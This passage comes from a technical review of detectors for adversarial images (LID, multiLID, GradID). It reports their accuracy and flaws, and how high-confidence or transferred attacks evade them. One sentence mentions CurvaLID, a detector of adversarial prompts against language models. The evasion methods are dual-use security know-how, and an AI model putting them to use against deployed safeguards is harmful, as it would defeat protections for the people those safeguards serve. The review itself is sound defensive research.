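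On CIFAR-10, the LID detector's AUC ranges from 82.38% for FGM to 99.78% for BIM-b, with 98.94% for Carlini-Wagner. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variances, as in the earlier example, the detector would catch about 82% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and about 16% of FGM attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

Perturbation size doesn't explain these differences. On CIFAR-10 the average L2 change was 0.37 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.48 for BIM-a and 2.74 for FGM, yet Carlini-Wagner was by far the easiest of the three to detect. This is consistent with the trend that Weerasinghe and colleagues found when they moved images progressively further in one direction, but that trend evidently doesn't carry over from one attack to another.

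The choice of test images probably affects the figures. Ma and colleagues discarded misclassified images, which removed 15% of the benign CIFAR-10 images. The discarded images probably include many that are ambiguous to the network and that a detector would wrongly flag, and a deployed detector would have to handle them. On MNIST, the classifier still correctly labelled 10–11% of the images from FGM, BIM and JSMA, so the adversarial set included some failed attacks.

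The paper gives only AUCs for these tests, but the conference slides add precision and recall for a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalization. For BIM, the AUC was 95.28%. The detector caught 88.98% of the adversarial images (recall), and 77.55% of the images it flagged were adversarial (precision). If the test set had the paper's ratio of one adversarial image to two benign or noisy ones, the false positive rate was about 13%, which is consistent with the reported accuracy of 87.74%.

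### One layer at a time

The paper's single-layer results are plots for CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and its text gives no AUC for any individual layer. Ma and colleagues write that LID begins to distinguish adversarial images (an AUC above 50%) only at the dense layers, so the input and the 17 convolution and pooling layers, 18 of the 26, are of little or no use on their own. The difference in LID becomes large at the softmax layer, where most of the 100 adversarial images in the plot score well above the benign and noisy ones. A single LID value can therefore carry a lot of information about this attack if it comes from the right layer.

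The geometry of the softmax layer suggests why. In a hypothetical batch with ten images from each of the ten classes, the network classifies every image with near certainty, so each output is close to 1 for one class and 0 for the others. Of a benign image's 20 nearest neighbours, nine are from its own class at a distance of, say, 0.01, and the other 11 are about 1.41 away, which gives an LID estimate of 0.45. A low-confidence Carlini-Wagner example barely gets the target label, so its output is split about evenly between two classes. It lies about 0.71 from the images of both classes and 1.22 from all others. Not counting the original image it was made from, it has 19 neighbours at 0.71 and one at 1.22, so its estimate is 1.9, more than four times as high.

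In this idealised case, LID measures how evenly the network divides its output between labels, and the highest class probability would measure the same thing without comparing the output to its neighbours. The high score also depends on the attack stopping near the boundary. An attack that made the network confident in the wrong label would move the output close to the outputs for benign images of that class, where LID is low.

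Choosing layers is harder in larger networks. Lorenz and colleagues warn that choosing them arbitrarily may give poor results, and note that Ma and colleagues used every layer only in fairly simple networks. In their own tests on wide residual networks, Lorenz and colleagues used one activation layer per residual block, which gives 13 layers for CIFAR-10 and 17 for ImageNet.

### Training on FGM and detecting other attacks

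A defender rarely knows which attack to expect. Ma and colleagues therefore trained the CIFAR-10 detectors on FGM, the simplest of the five attacks, and tested them on the other four. The figures in brackets are the changes relative to a detector trained on the attack being tested.

| Score | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | 69.15 (+0.77) | 89.71 (−8.99) | 85.72 (−0.05) | 91.22 (−0.13) |
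| BU | 81.67 (+0.07) | 2.65 (−94.67) | 86.79 (−0.57) | 91.27 (−0.12) |
| LID, all layers | 82.30 (−0.21) | 91.61 (−8.17) | 89.93 (−5.94) | 93.32 (−5.62) |

*AUC in percent after training on FGM, from Ma and colleagues.*

Bayesian uncertainty's AUC of 2.65% on BIM-b is close to zero, which means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give 97.35%, almost the same as the 97.32% it reached after training on BIM-b.

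Ma and colleagues offer an explanation. FGM examples tend to have a higher dropout variance than benign images, so the detector learned to treat high variance as a sign of an attack. BIM-b continues to perturb an image long after the label has changed. Its examples are so far inside the wrong class that switching off half of the units hardly affects the output, so their variance is even lower than that of benign images. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Feinman and colleagues in which only 4% of BIM-b examples had a higher uncertainty than benign images, compared with at least 74.7% for other attacks.

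A defender who used dropout variance as a single score and flagged unusually high values would miss nearly all BIM-b examples. Flagging unusually low values as well would catch many of them, but would split the permitted false positives between the two sides. Training on the same attack doesn't guarantee that the detector learns the right direction. On MNIST, Bayesian uncertainty scored 32.37% on FGM and 25.46% on BIM-b after training on those same attacks. The paper doesn't explain this, but one possibility is that most of the adversarial images had low variance, a few had extremely high variance, and those few determined the direction the regression learned.

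The LID detector did not reverse on any of the four attacks, which is evidence that different attacks affect LID in similar ways. But on JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, it lost more from the change of attack than the other two scores did. On Carlini-Wagner, it led the better of the two single scores by 7.6 points when trained on that attack, but by only 2.1 when trained on FGM. On JSMA, the lead fell from 8.5 points to 3.1. Most of LID's advantage on these two attacks therefore came from fitting the layer weights to the attack. Under the same normal model as before, the drop from 98.94% to 93.32% would cut the detection rate at 1% false positives from about 82% to 42%.

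Ma and colleagues call this a preliminary investigation, and it covers one training attack on one dataset. All five attacks use gradients from the same network. Ma and colleagues had also chosen k for its average AUC over all five, so the attacks were not entirely new to the detector. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* later retested the detector under the easier protocol, training and testing it on one attack at a time.

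### The originals in the reference batch

Algorithm 1 compares each adversarial image with the benign batch it was made from, so one of the 100 possible neighbours is the image's unaltered original. A deployed detector would not have the original, since it receives only what the attacker sends.

In the early layers, the regression could detect an adversarial example because its original is among the neighbours. An adversarial example is usually far closer to its original than to any other image, and one very small distance lowers the LID estimate sharply. In the earlier example, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 gave an LID of 1.7. If the original lies at distance 0.1, the four nearest distances become 0.1, 1, 2 and 3, and the estimate falls to 0.8. The regression could use this drop even though it has nothing to do with the dimension of the data.

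The paper gives two accounts of how the detector handles test images. Ma and colleagues first describe computing a new input's LID from a batch of normal training examples, which would exclude the input's own original. In describing the experiments, however, they write that they computed the test images' scores with steps 1–19 of Algorithm 1, which would include it. The released code follows the second account. In *lid adversarial subspace detection*, Ma (2018) passes only the benign, noisy and adversarial versions of the test images to the LID function and compares each batch with its own originals. The code then divides the results into training and test sets by whole batches, so at least no batch contributes to both.

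The code also differs from the printed formula by dropping the smallest of each input's distances to the batch. A benign image is itself in the batch, so the dropped distance is its zero distance to itself. For an adversarial image, the code drops the distance to its original, as long as the original is the nearest image. In the early layers this removes the clue completely, and both versions of the image are compared with the same 99 others.

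In the late layers, an attack may have moved the activations so far that another image is nearer than the original, and the code then drops a genuine neighbour. Suppose k is 4, and a benign and an adversarial image each have genuine neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The benign image keeps 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives an estimate of 1.7, while the adversarial image keeps 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 2.4.

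With 20 neighbours the difference is smaller but still noticeable. If distances follow the power law exactly and the attack leaves the true LID unchanged, using neighbours 2–21 instead of 1–20 raises the average estimate by about 16%. That alone would give a single layer an AUC of about 67% instead of the correct 50%. This is far below 98.94%, although the regression can add up such shifts over several layers. Including noisy images does not correct the error. Their originals usually remain the nearest images, so they are treated like benign ones, and only the adversarial images get inflated scores.

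In use, a new benign image would not be in the reference batch, so the same function would drop its true nearest neighbour and raise its LID estimate by about the same 16%. A detector trained on the uninflated benign scores might then raise more false alarms than the tests suggest.

None of this establishes how much the published AUCs depend on the originals. Neither the paper nor the code includes a run with the originals removed, and there appears to be no published measurement of the effect. The released code also differs from the version behind the paper's tables. According to its notes, Ma added batch normalization in September 2018, and the code uses a different range of pixel values. Later descriptions by Lorenz and colleagues and in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* define the reference set only as a mini-batch of clean examples, which may or may not contain the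 original. A rerun could measure the effect by comparing every benign, noisy and adversarial test image with the same separate set of training images.

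## Keeping every neighbour distance, and measuring dimension in gradients

Ma and colleagues measure 20 distances per layer and average their log ratios into one LID estimate. Lorenz and colleagues argue that the average discards much of what separates adversarial from benign images, so they give the classifier all 20 values as a vector they call multiLID. A more recent detector, GradID, keeps a single estimate of dimension but measures it in the gradients of the network's parameters. Its designers expect attacks to lower the dimension there.

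### What the average discards

Lorenz and colleagues plotted LID estimates for a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, and found several peaks as well as the long tail mentioned earlier. LID also separated some attacks from benign images much better than others. They proposed keeping the terms of the average separate, choosing the layers more carefully, and replacing logistic regression with a classifier that allows curved boundaries.

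For neighbours at distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k, entry i of the multiLID vector is

mᵢ = −ln(rᵢ / r_k)

and the LID estimate is 1 divided by the mean of the entries. Points with the same LID can have quite different vectors:

| Distances to four neighbours | multiLID vector | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5, 3, 4, 4 | 2.08, 0.29, 0, 0 | 1.7 |

The neighbours in the top row are evenly spaced, while the bottom row has one close neighbour and three distant ones. Both points have the same LID, but a threshold on the first entry can separate them. When Lorenz and colleagues compared 100 benign images with 100 FGSM examples, the entries for the nearest neighbours were clearly higher for the benign images. This means that the benign images had more neighbours that were much closer than the 20th.

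With 13 layers and 20 neighbours per layer, each image gets 260 features. The last entry for each layer is always ln 1 = 0, so only 247 features can vary. The ImageNet network has 17 layers and therefore 340 features.

These features probably do not measure dimension. If distances followed the power law behind the LID estimator exactly, the average log ratio would contain all their information about a layer's LID, and the shape of the profile would add nothing. Any benefit from unfolding must therefore come from departures from that law, or from the change of scale, since the entries average to 1/LID rather than LID. Such departures are likely in batches of 100 images that mix many classes.

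The number of neighbours supports the same conclusion. Lorenz and colleagues report that three neighbours per layer would be enough for high accuracy against one of the attacks in AutoAttack, although their appendix recommends ten. An LID estimate from three neighbours has a standard error of 58%, so it gives very little information about dimension.

### Perfect scores on familiar attacks

The main experiments cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet, with six attacks. For each attack, Lorenz and colleagues trained the detector on 1,600 benign and 1,600 attacked images and tested it on a balanced set of 400. They did not include the noisy images that Ma and colleagues had counted as benign. For comparison, they ran the original LID detector on the same layers:

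| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5 | 100.0 | 89.1 |
| BIM | 96.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 99.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| AutoAttack | 96.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 94.7 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.2 | 56.3 | 62.0 |

*AUC of the original LID detector in percent, on wide residual networks, from Lorenz and colleagues.*

MultiLID with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 100.0% in all 18 of these cases and on a second type of network, VGG-16.

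On the two datasets with more classes, the original detector barely detects DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. This is a large drop from the 98.94% that Ma and colleagues reported for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that Lorenz and colleagues left out the softmax layer, where LID had differed most.

A perfect score on 400 images is weaker evidence than it looks. If 200 of them are benign and the detector flags none, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The previous section's concern about originals in the reference batch is more serious. Lorenz and colleagues built on the code of Ma and colleagues, which can drop a genuine neighbour from an adversarial image's list but not from a benign image's. Under the power law, this lowers the average log ratio by about 14% and the first multiLID entry by about 27%, so unfolding would make such an error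 easier for a classifier to exploit.

*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (Lorenz, Durall and Keuper, 2024) proposes another detector and reports lower figures for multiLID alongside it. On ImageNet, against PGD with the same limit of 8/255, multiLID has an AUC of 95.45% and wrongly flags 10.5% of benign images. In the earlier paper, even the original LID detector reached 100% on this attack. Against AutoAttack, multiLID still reaches 99.98%.

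Lorenz and colleagues don't explain the drop. They built the 2024 datasets so that no adversarial example had its original among the benign images. That would fit the suspicion about the reference batch, but the classifiers under attack may also have differed. Rerunning the earlier experiment with separate reference images would show whether the reference batch explains the drop.

### Which of the three changes helped

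An ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time, gives some idea of what each change contributes. It uses CIFAR-10 and starts from the three layers used by an earlier detector, which are the outputs of the network's convolutional blocks.

| Features and classifier | Numbers per image | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, 3 layers | 3 | 90.29 | 77.79 | 73.79 | 81.20 |
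| LID, 13 layers | 13 | 99.81 | 95.73 | 93.02 | 98.81 |
| multiLID, 3 layers | 60 | 100.00 | 98.68 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| multiLID, 13 layers | 260 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| multiLID, 13 layers, random forest | 260 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

*AUC in percent, from Lorenz and colleagues. All rows but the last use logistic regression.*

Changing the layers raises the average AUC over the four attacks from 80.8% to 96.8%, while unfolding alone raises it to 99.7%. After unfolding, the random forest can add almost nothing to the AUC, because logistic regression on multiLID already reaches at least 99.8% across all datasets. The forest does raise the F1 score from 98–99.9% to 100%, mainly on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

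The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the changes, because the better layer setting also has more layers, and every improvement gives the classifier more features. Lorenz and colleagues didn't test 60 features of some other kind, or a random forest on plain LID with a familiar attack. Apparently the same 13-layer LID detector scores 91.2% on Carlini-Wagner in the main results and 98.81% in the ablation, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

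The perfect scores also did not depend on any single number. The last layers mattered most on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the logistic regression reached its highest AUC on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner only with the full vector.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

The appendix contains a much harder test. Lorenz and colleagues trained each detector on one attack and tested it on the other five, for both LID and multiLID. The results on ImageNet after training on Carlini-Wagner are the most striking:

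| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, logistic regression | 53.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| multiLID, logistic regression | 59.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 62.9 |
| LID, random forest | 52.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 34.2 | 100.0 |
| multiLID, random forest | 56.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 33.4 | 100.0 |

*AUC in percent on ImageNet, from Lorenz and colleagues.*

The LID detector separates AutoAttack examples from benign images perfectly but in the wrong direction (AUC 0.0%), ranking the benign images as more likely to be adversarial. Detectors trained on DeepFool fail in the same way, with AUCs of 0.0–1.0% on BIM, PGD and AutoAttack. Unfolding doesn't prevent the reversal.

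Lorenz and colleagues note that some combinations don't transfer, but they don't explain the reversal. It probably happens because Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool stop just past the class boundary, while BIM, PGD and AutoAttack can use the full allowed perturbation of 8/255 and may end deep inside the wrong class. Dropout variance reversed for a similar reason when Ma and colleagues trained on FGM and tested on BIM-b. The effect also depends on the network, since on CIFAR-10 the LID detector trained on Carlini-Wagner still reached AUCs of about 70–75% on BIM, PGD and AutoAttack.

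The random forest avoids most of the reversals, perhaps because a decision tree can flag both unusually high and unusually low values. Its AUCs of 33–34% on AutoAttack are puzzling, because AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, which the forest detects perfectly. These AUCs are averages over runs with a spread of 34 points for LID and 42 for multiLID, so the forest probably learned a usable rule in some runs and a reversed one in others.

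Averaging over all 30 pairs of different attacks changes the conclusion about unfolding. With logistic regression, unfolding raises the mean AUC from 59% to 93% on CIFAR-10, but only from 43% to 52% on ImageNet. With a random forest, the mean goes from 91% to 94% on CIFAR-10 and from 75% to 74% on ImageNet. The choice of classifier hardly mattered on familiar attacks but makes a large difference on new ones. On ImageNet, multiLID no longer outperforms LID when both use a random forest.

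Some of the failures come only from the threshold. On ImageNet, the multiLID forest trained on Carlini-Wagner has an AUC of 100% on PGD but an accuracy of 52.6%. It ranks every attack above every benign image, but its default threshold puts nearly all the images on the same side. A defender could fix this by setting the threshold from benign scores, though that wouldn't help a detector with an AUC of 0%. Other failures look numerical. The LID regression trained on BIM has an AUC of exactly 50.0% on the closely related PGD, as it would if it gave every image the same output.

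Lorenz and colleagues "do not claim to have solved the actual problem", because they tested each attack separately and with fixed settings. They add that the detector needs testing against attacks designed to avoid detection before anyone deploys it. They didn't try such an attack.

The same features also work well on a task that involves no attack. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2023), in *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used multiLID and a random forest to tell photographs of bedrooms from images made by diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Accuracy was 100% for each of seven generators, but a detector trained on one generator did badly on the others, and it needed blurred and compressed training images to cope with blur and compression. The network that supplied the activations had never been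 trained, so it had learned no class boundaries that an image could cross. MultiLID can therefore pick up many kinds of difference between two sets of images, and high accuracy doesn't reveal which kind the classifier used.

### Dimension in the gradients

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) again use a single number in *GradID*. For each input, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each one. To save time, they use only the last layer or the last few layers. The attacks described earlier use the gradient with respect to the pixels instead.

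Their argument starts from earlier work that found adversarial examples in steep, narrow valleys of the loss and benign inputs in wide, flat ones. They propose that a steep valley forces the parameter gradients into a few directions, while a flat one lets them spread out. A set of adversarial gradients should then have a lower intrinsic dimension than a set of benign ones. They test this hypothesis with experiments but do not prove it.

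In activations, Ma and colleagues expected the opposite, a higher LID for adversarial examples, and usually found it. In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) also expect a higher LID for adversarial prompts, which are texts written to make a language model produce harmful output. They measure it in a small network trained to recognise which collection a benign prompt came from. A defender therefore cannot rely on the LID of adversarial inputs being shifted in the same direction in every space.

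The opposite sign may come from the choice of comparison points as well as the space. Ma and colleagues measure how an adversarial image lies among benign ones, so an image far from all of them gets a high estimate, while Razmjoo and colleagues measure how adversarial gradients lie among each other. Even in the same space, a tight cluster of attacks far from the benign data could have a high dimension by the first measure and a low one by the second.

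#### Batches and single inputs

GradID's batch mode uses a federated learning setting, in which many clients train a shared model on their own data and send gradients to a central server. The server estimates the dimension of each client's set of gradients and flags the client if the estimate differs from a trusted benign value by more than a threshold. Razmjoo and colleagues simulated one honest client and four malicious ones, which used FGSM, PGD, BIM and DeepFool. On SVHN, the method was more than 95% accurate, while detectors based on average gradient length or the model's confidence often failed. They chose the threshold using both benign and adversarial batches, so it isn't independent of the attacks. The method also can't identify which inputs in a flagged batch are adversarial.

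The single-input mode starts with a reference set of benign gradients (50 in the SVHN experiment). It adds the new input's gradient, estimates the dimension of the enlarged set, and flags the input if the estimate is unusually low or high. Success in this mode doesn't confirm that attacks lower the dimension, because one outlying gradient can raise the estimate. For example, if the local estimates at the 50 benign gradients average 5, and the new gradient's ten nearest neighbours lie at distances 99.1, 99.2, and so on up to 100, then its own local estimate is about 200, which raises the average over all 51 to 8.8.

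On SVHN, this mode was 85.4% accurate overall. On CIFAR-10 and on a subset of COCO, a collection of more complex photographs, its detection rates were:

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| COCO | 93.9 | 95.3 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 87.6 |

*Detection rate in percent, from Razmjoo and colleagues.*

These detection rates are high for a single score, but the false positive rate is also high. Razmjoo and colleagues set the two thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles of 1,000 benign images, so about 20% of benign inputs fall outside them. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, even a detector that catches every attack at this setting raises about 200 false alarms for each attack. Razmjoo and colleagues don't report a detection rate at 1% false positives for these two datasets.

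GradID beats all ten other methods in Razmjoo and colleagues' comparison, the best of which detects 77.9–86.9% on CIFAR-10. However, they took those figures from another publication, so the false positive rates may not match. They cite it as a 2019 paper, but several of the methods in the table are newer than that.

#### The true label

Razmjoo and colleagues define the loss with the true label y, so their single-input algorithm takes the pair (x*, y*) as input. In the adversarial tests, y* is the correct label of the original image. A deployed detector doesn't have this label, and if it did, it could just check whether the classifier's answer was right.

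The formula for the last layer's gradient shows how much the label gives away. Let p be the vector of class probabilities, e_y a vector with 1 for label y and 0 elsewhere, and h the activations entering the last layer. Differentiating the loss with respect to that layer's weights W gives

∇_W L = (p − e_y) hᵀ

so the gradient's length is ‖p − e_y‖ · ‖h‖. Suppose that the classifier gives a benign image's correct label a probability of 99% and puts the other 1% on one wrong label. Then ‖p − e_y‖ is about 0.014. If an attack swaps the two probabilities and y is still the correct label, the value is about 1.4, a hundred times as large. With the predicted label in place of the true one, it is 0.014 for both images, and this difference vanishes.

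Much of GradID's success on single inputs could therefore come from knowing which images the classifier got wrong. Average gradient length should have benefited from the same information in the batch tests, so its poor results there are surprising. Perhaps the classifier also got many benign images wrong, or was unsure of them. Razmjoo and colleagues report no run with predicted labels, so we don't know how useful the dimension estimate is without the true label. The federated setting is less affected because clients have labels for their own training data, but a malicious client could alter the gradients before sending them.

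Other gradient-based detectors don't need the true label. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduces "confounding labels", which combine several classes and so don't depend on the correct answer. The default label in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) marks every class as correct at once, and an alternative combines the classes the model ranks highest. GradID could use either kind of label, but the difference in dimension might not remain. Gradient scores can also respond to errors that no attacker caused. *GraN* (2020), a detector based on gradient length, flags ordinary misclassified images as well as adversarial ones, and its designers present this as a strength.

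Razmjoo and colleagues list their focus on non-adaptive attacks as a limitation and leave stronger attacks to future work. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 2 and did not adapt it to the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector would also have to keep the estimated dimension between the two thresholds, where about 80% of benign images fall.

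## Where the LID detector fails when the attack changes

The LID results so far all come from attackers who didn't know about the detector. Ma and colleagues also tested their method against an informed attack by adding a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner attack and running it on 1,000 benign images. Against a detector that used LID only in the layer before softmax, the attack failed for 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. Against the full detector, it failed every time. They concluded that an attack that also tries to lower LID is no harder for their method to detect, whereas Carlini and Wagner had evaded kernel density with the same approach.

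The one-layer version is the closest the paper comes to testing a single score against an informed attacker. The full detector's perfect result is weaker than it looks, because the attack tried to lower LID in only one layer, while the CIFAR-10 detector uses 26 LID estimates.

### Why the informed attack failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined this test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and concluded that the attack's search had got stuck. The attack had no limit on the L2 distance, so even a benign photograph of another class would count as a success, and the detector accepts most of those. Successful examples must therefore exist, and a failure rate above zero shows only that the search didn't find them.

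The search got stuck because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the input moves. The gradient describes how the LID estimate responds to a tiny move while the neighbours stay the same. Suppose the four nearest images lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives an estimate of 1.7, and a fifth lies at distance 4.1, on the opposite side from the fourth. The input then moves one unit away from the fourth image, while the first three distances stay the same. With the old neighbours, the estimate would fall to 1.3. But the fifth image is now 3.1 away and replaces the fourth, so the estimate rises to 2.5. A search that follows such gradients keeps taking steps that only appear to help. Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting images either didn't fool the classifier or still had LID scores that the detector flagged.

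The failure rates of 95.7–100% are therefore weak evidence of robustness. They measure how often one search method fails against a nearest-neighbour score, and a better method might succeed much more often. Athalye and colleagues didn't try to build one, because they found that an attacker doesn't need to know about the detector to evade it.

### Confident mistakes pass as benign

Athalye and colleagues obtained the CIFAR-10 detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, and trained another on FGSM examples. They attacked only the classifier, aiming for high confidence in the wrong label and a small L-infinity distance from the original image. With that distance limited to 0.015, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector classified 97% of the adversarial examples as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

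That is a detection rate of 3% at a false positive rate of 2%, hardly better than flagging images at random. The perturbations were also smaller than the average in the FGM examples on which Ma and colleagues tested their detector. If no pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by more than 0.015, the L2 distance can't exceed 0.83, while those FGM examples averaged 2.74.

The paper's summary table lists a different result for LID, 5% accuracy at the looser limit of 0.031, with no explanation of why the classifier would be more accurate under a looser limit. Perhaps the 5% also counts flagged examples as failed attacks. Whichever figure is right, the attack succeeded on nearly every image.

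This experiment changed both the confidence and the distance measure, so it can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether a detector trained on high-confidence examples would recognise them.

### Training on the right confidence level

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this on 1,000 correctly classified test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks that Ma and colleagues had released, without taking the detector into account. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD, a variant that adds an L1 penalty, at five values of the confidence parameter κ. For every combination, they trained a separate LID detector on the same attack with the same κ, using the default settings of Ma and colleagues, so each detector was trained with information about the attack that a real defender would rarely have.

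| κ | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | EAD (elastic-net rule), CIFAR-10 | EAD (L1 rule), CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2 (99.1) | 42.9 (82.2) | 64.7 (93.9) | 58.6 (89.2) |
| 10 | 65.4 (93.9) | 60.4 (92.3) | 49.8 (87.2) | 53.8 (86.0) |
| 20 | 43.2 (83.2) | 46.9 (87.1) | 43.6 (84.6) | 36.8 (78.6) |
| 30 | 43.3 (82.9) | 44.3 (82.9) | 41.5 (81.4) | 31.5 (77.8) |
| 40 | 40.4 (82.9) | 41.3 (82.9) | 41.7 (83.0) | 48.9 (81.9) |

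*Detection rate in percent, with the AUC in brackets, from Lu and colleagues.*

At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the detector reaches an AUC of 99.1% against Carlini-Wagner, close to the 98.94% that Ma and colleagues reported. At κ = 20 it catches 43% of the examples instead of 89%, even though it was trained on exactly this kind of example. So unsuitable training data doesn't fully explain the failure that Athalye and colleagues found.

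Lu and colleagues give no threshold or false positive rate, so their detection rates are hard to compare with each other. Under the normal model from the first section, 89% detection with an AUC of 99.1% would imply about 2% false positives, and 43% detection with an AUC of 83.2% would imply about 6%. If both false positive rates were 1%, the detection rates would be roughly 84% and 17%. If the scores even loosely follow this model, the published rates understate the decline in detection.

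The EAD results are less regular. The attack has two versions, which differ only in whether they pick the final image from the successful candidates by a combined L1 and L2 distance (the elastic-net rule) or by L1 alone. At κ = 0, the detector catches 43% of examples from one version and 65% from the other. At κ = 10 the order is reversed, with 60% and 50%. Each entry appears to come from a single run, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 43%. But both rates at κ = 0 are far below the 89% for Carlini-Wagner, which supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion that LID does poorly on EAD even at low confidence.

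On MNIST, Lu and colleagues report an AUC of 89.2% even at κ = 0, compared with 99.24% in the original paper, and they don't comment on the difference. Their MNIST results therefore reflect a weaker detector from the start as well as the effect of higher confidence.

They also trained detectors on all five confidence levels together, with five times as many adversarial examples, but no detection rate on either dataset exceeded 45%. For Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 89% to 45% and the AUC from 99.1% to 84.2%. The drop in AUC means that a better threshold wouldn't have restored the earlier performance.

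The likely cause is the logistic regression, which learns one weight per layer. If a low-confidence attack raises LID in a late layer and a high-confidence attack leaves it normal or lowers it, no single weight suits both. The regression can then use only what the two kinds of example have in common. On CIFAR-10, this shared signal seems to be much the same in every case, because detection rates are 42–45% for all 15 combinations of attack and κ. The signal could be a real but weak property of adversarial examples. It could also come from the reference-batch error described earlier, since Lu and colleagues used the default settings of the released code, but nobody seems to have checked either explanation.

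### Matching the confidence of benign images

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the mixed-confidence experiment on a different CIFAR-10 network, a 20-layer ResNet, while testing their own detector. For each adversarial image, they drew κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. They chose this range so that the classifier would be about as confident about the adversarial images as about benign ones. They trained the LID detector on 1,000 of the adversarial images and their originals.

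| Training examples | Test examples | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, not mixed | same attack | 99.0 | 55 | 98 |
| mixed κ | mixed κ | 64.9 | 1 | 6 |
| mixed κ | κ = 0 | 44.5 | 0 | 6 |
| mixed κ | κ = 50 | 81.6 | 23 | 43 |

*Results for the LID detector in percent, from Yang and colleagues.*

Once benign and adversarial images had similar confidence levels, the detector caught 1% of the attacks at 1% false positives. The top row has an AUC of 99.0%, for which the normal model predicts a detection rate of about 83% at 1% false positives, but the measured rate was 55%.

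The results at κ = 50 complicate the idea that high confidence defeats LID, because these examples were easier to detect than the mixed ones. Detection fell slightly below chance on the κ = 0 examples, which LID had become known for detecting. Yang and colleagues found the same order with PGD, where they varied the size of the perturbation instead of κ, with AUCs of 93.5% for high-confidence examples, 81.2% for mixed ones and 57.8% for low-confidence ones. They suggest that LID and similar scores may only describe adversarial examples near the class boundary. Their table better fits an account in which LID responds to confidence in both directions, and a detector works when its training and test examples lie on the same side.

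Their tests on unfamiliar attacks support the same conclusion. After training on Carlini-Wagner without mixing, the LID detector had AUCs of 98–99% on DeepFool, JSMA and the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's decisions. All three tend to end close to the class boundary. The AUC was 76.3% on PGD and 61.0% on FGSM, and at a 1% false positive rate the detector caught 8% and 7% of these examples, respectively. The multiLID transfer results on ImageNet show a similar split between attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that perturb the input up to a fixed limit.

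High confidence doesn't always defeat LID. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* retested the detector on high-confidence attacks with an L-infinity limit, training it on each attack separately. On MNIST, it caught 69% of them at a limit of 80/255 and 99.9% at 128/255, with almost no false positives. The larger limit is not subtle, since it lets every pixel change by half its range. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 45% at 8/255 and 65% at 16/255, but wrongly flagged 15% and 19% of benign images. Results were nearly the same as at 16/255 for a zero-confidence L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner, with 65% detection and 21% false positives. In this retest, confidence made little difference on CIFAR-10, and even the low-confidence attack was hard to detect without many false alarms.

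### Examples made on another model

Lu and colleagues also tested examples transferred from networks that Carlini and Wagner had released. They again trained each LID detector on examples made with the same attack and κ, but these were made on the model under attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged only 1% of the transferred Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0 and 16% at κ = 20.

These rates look terrible, but most of the examples were harmless. At κ = 0, the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 96.3% of them correctly. By the definition in the first section they aren't adversarial examples for this classifier at all, and a detector that ignores them does no damage. What matters is how many examples both fool the classifier and escape the detector. Lu and colleagues don't report this number, but it follows from the rates they do report:

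| Attack | κ | CIFAR-10: fool the classifier | CIFAR-10: also escape detection | MNIST: fool the classifier | MNIST: also escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
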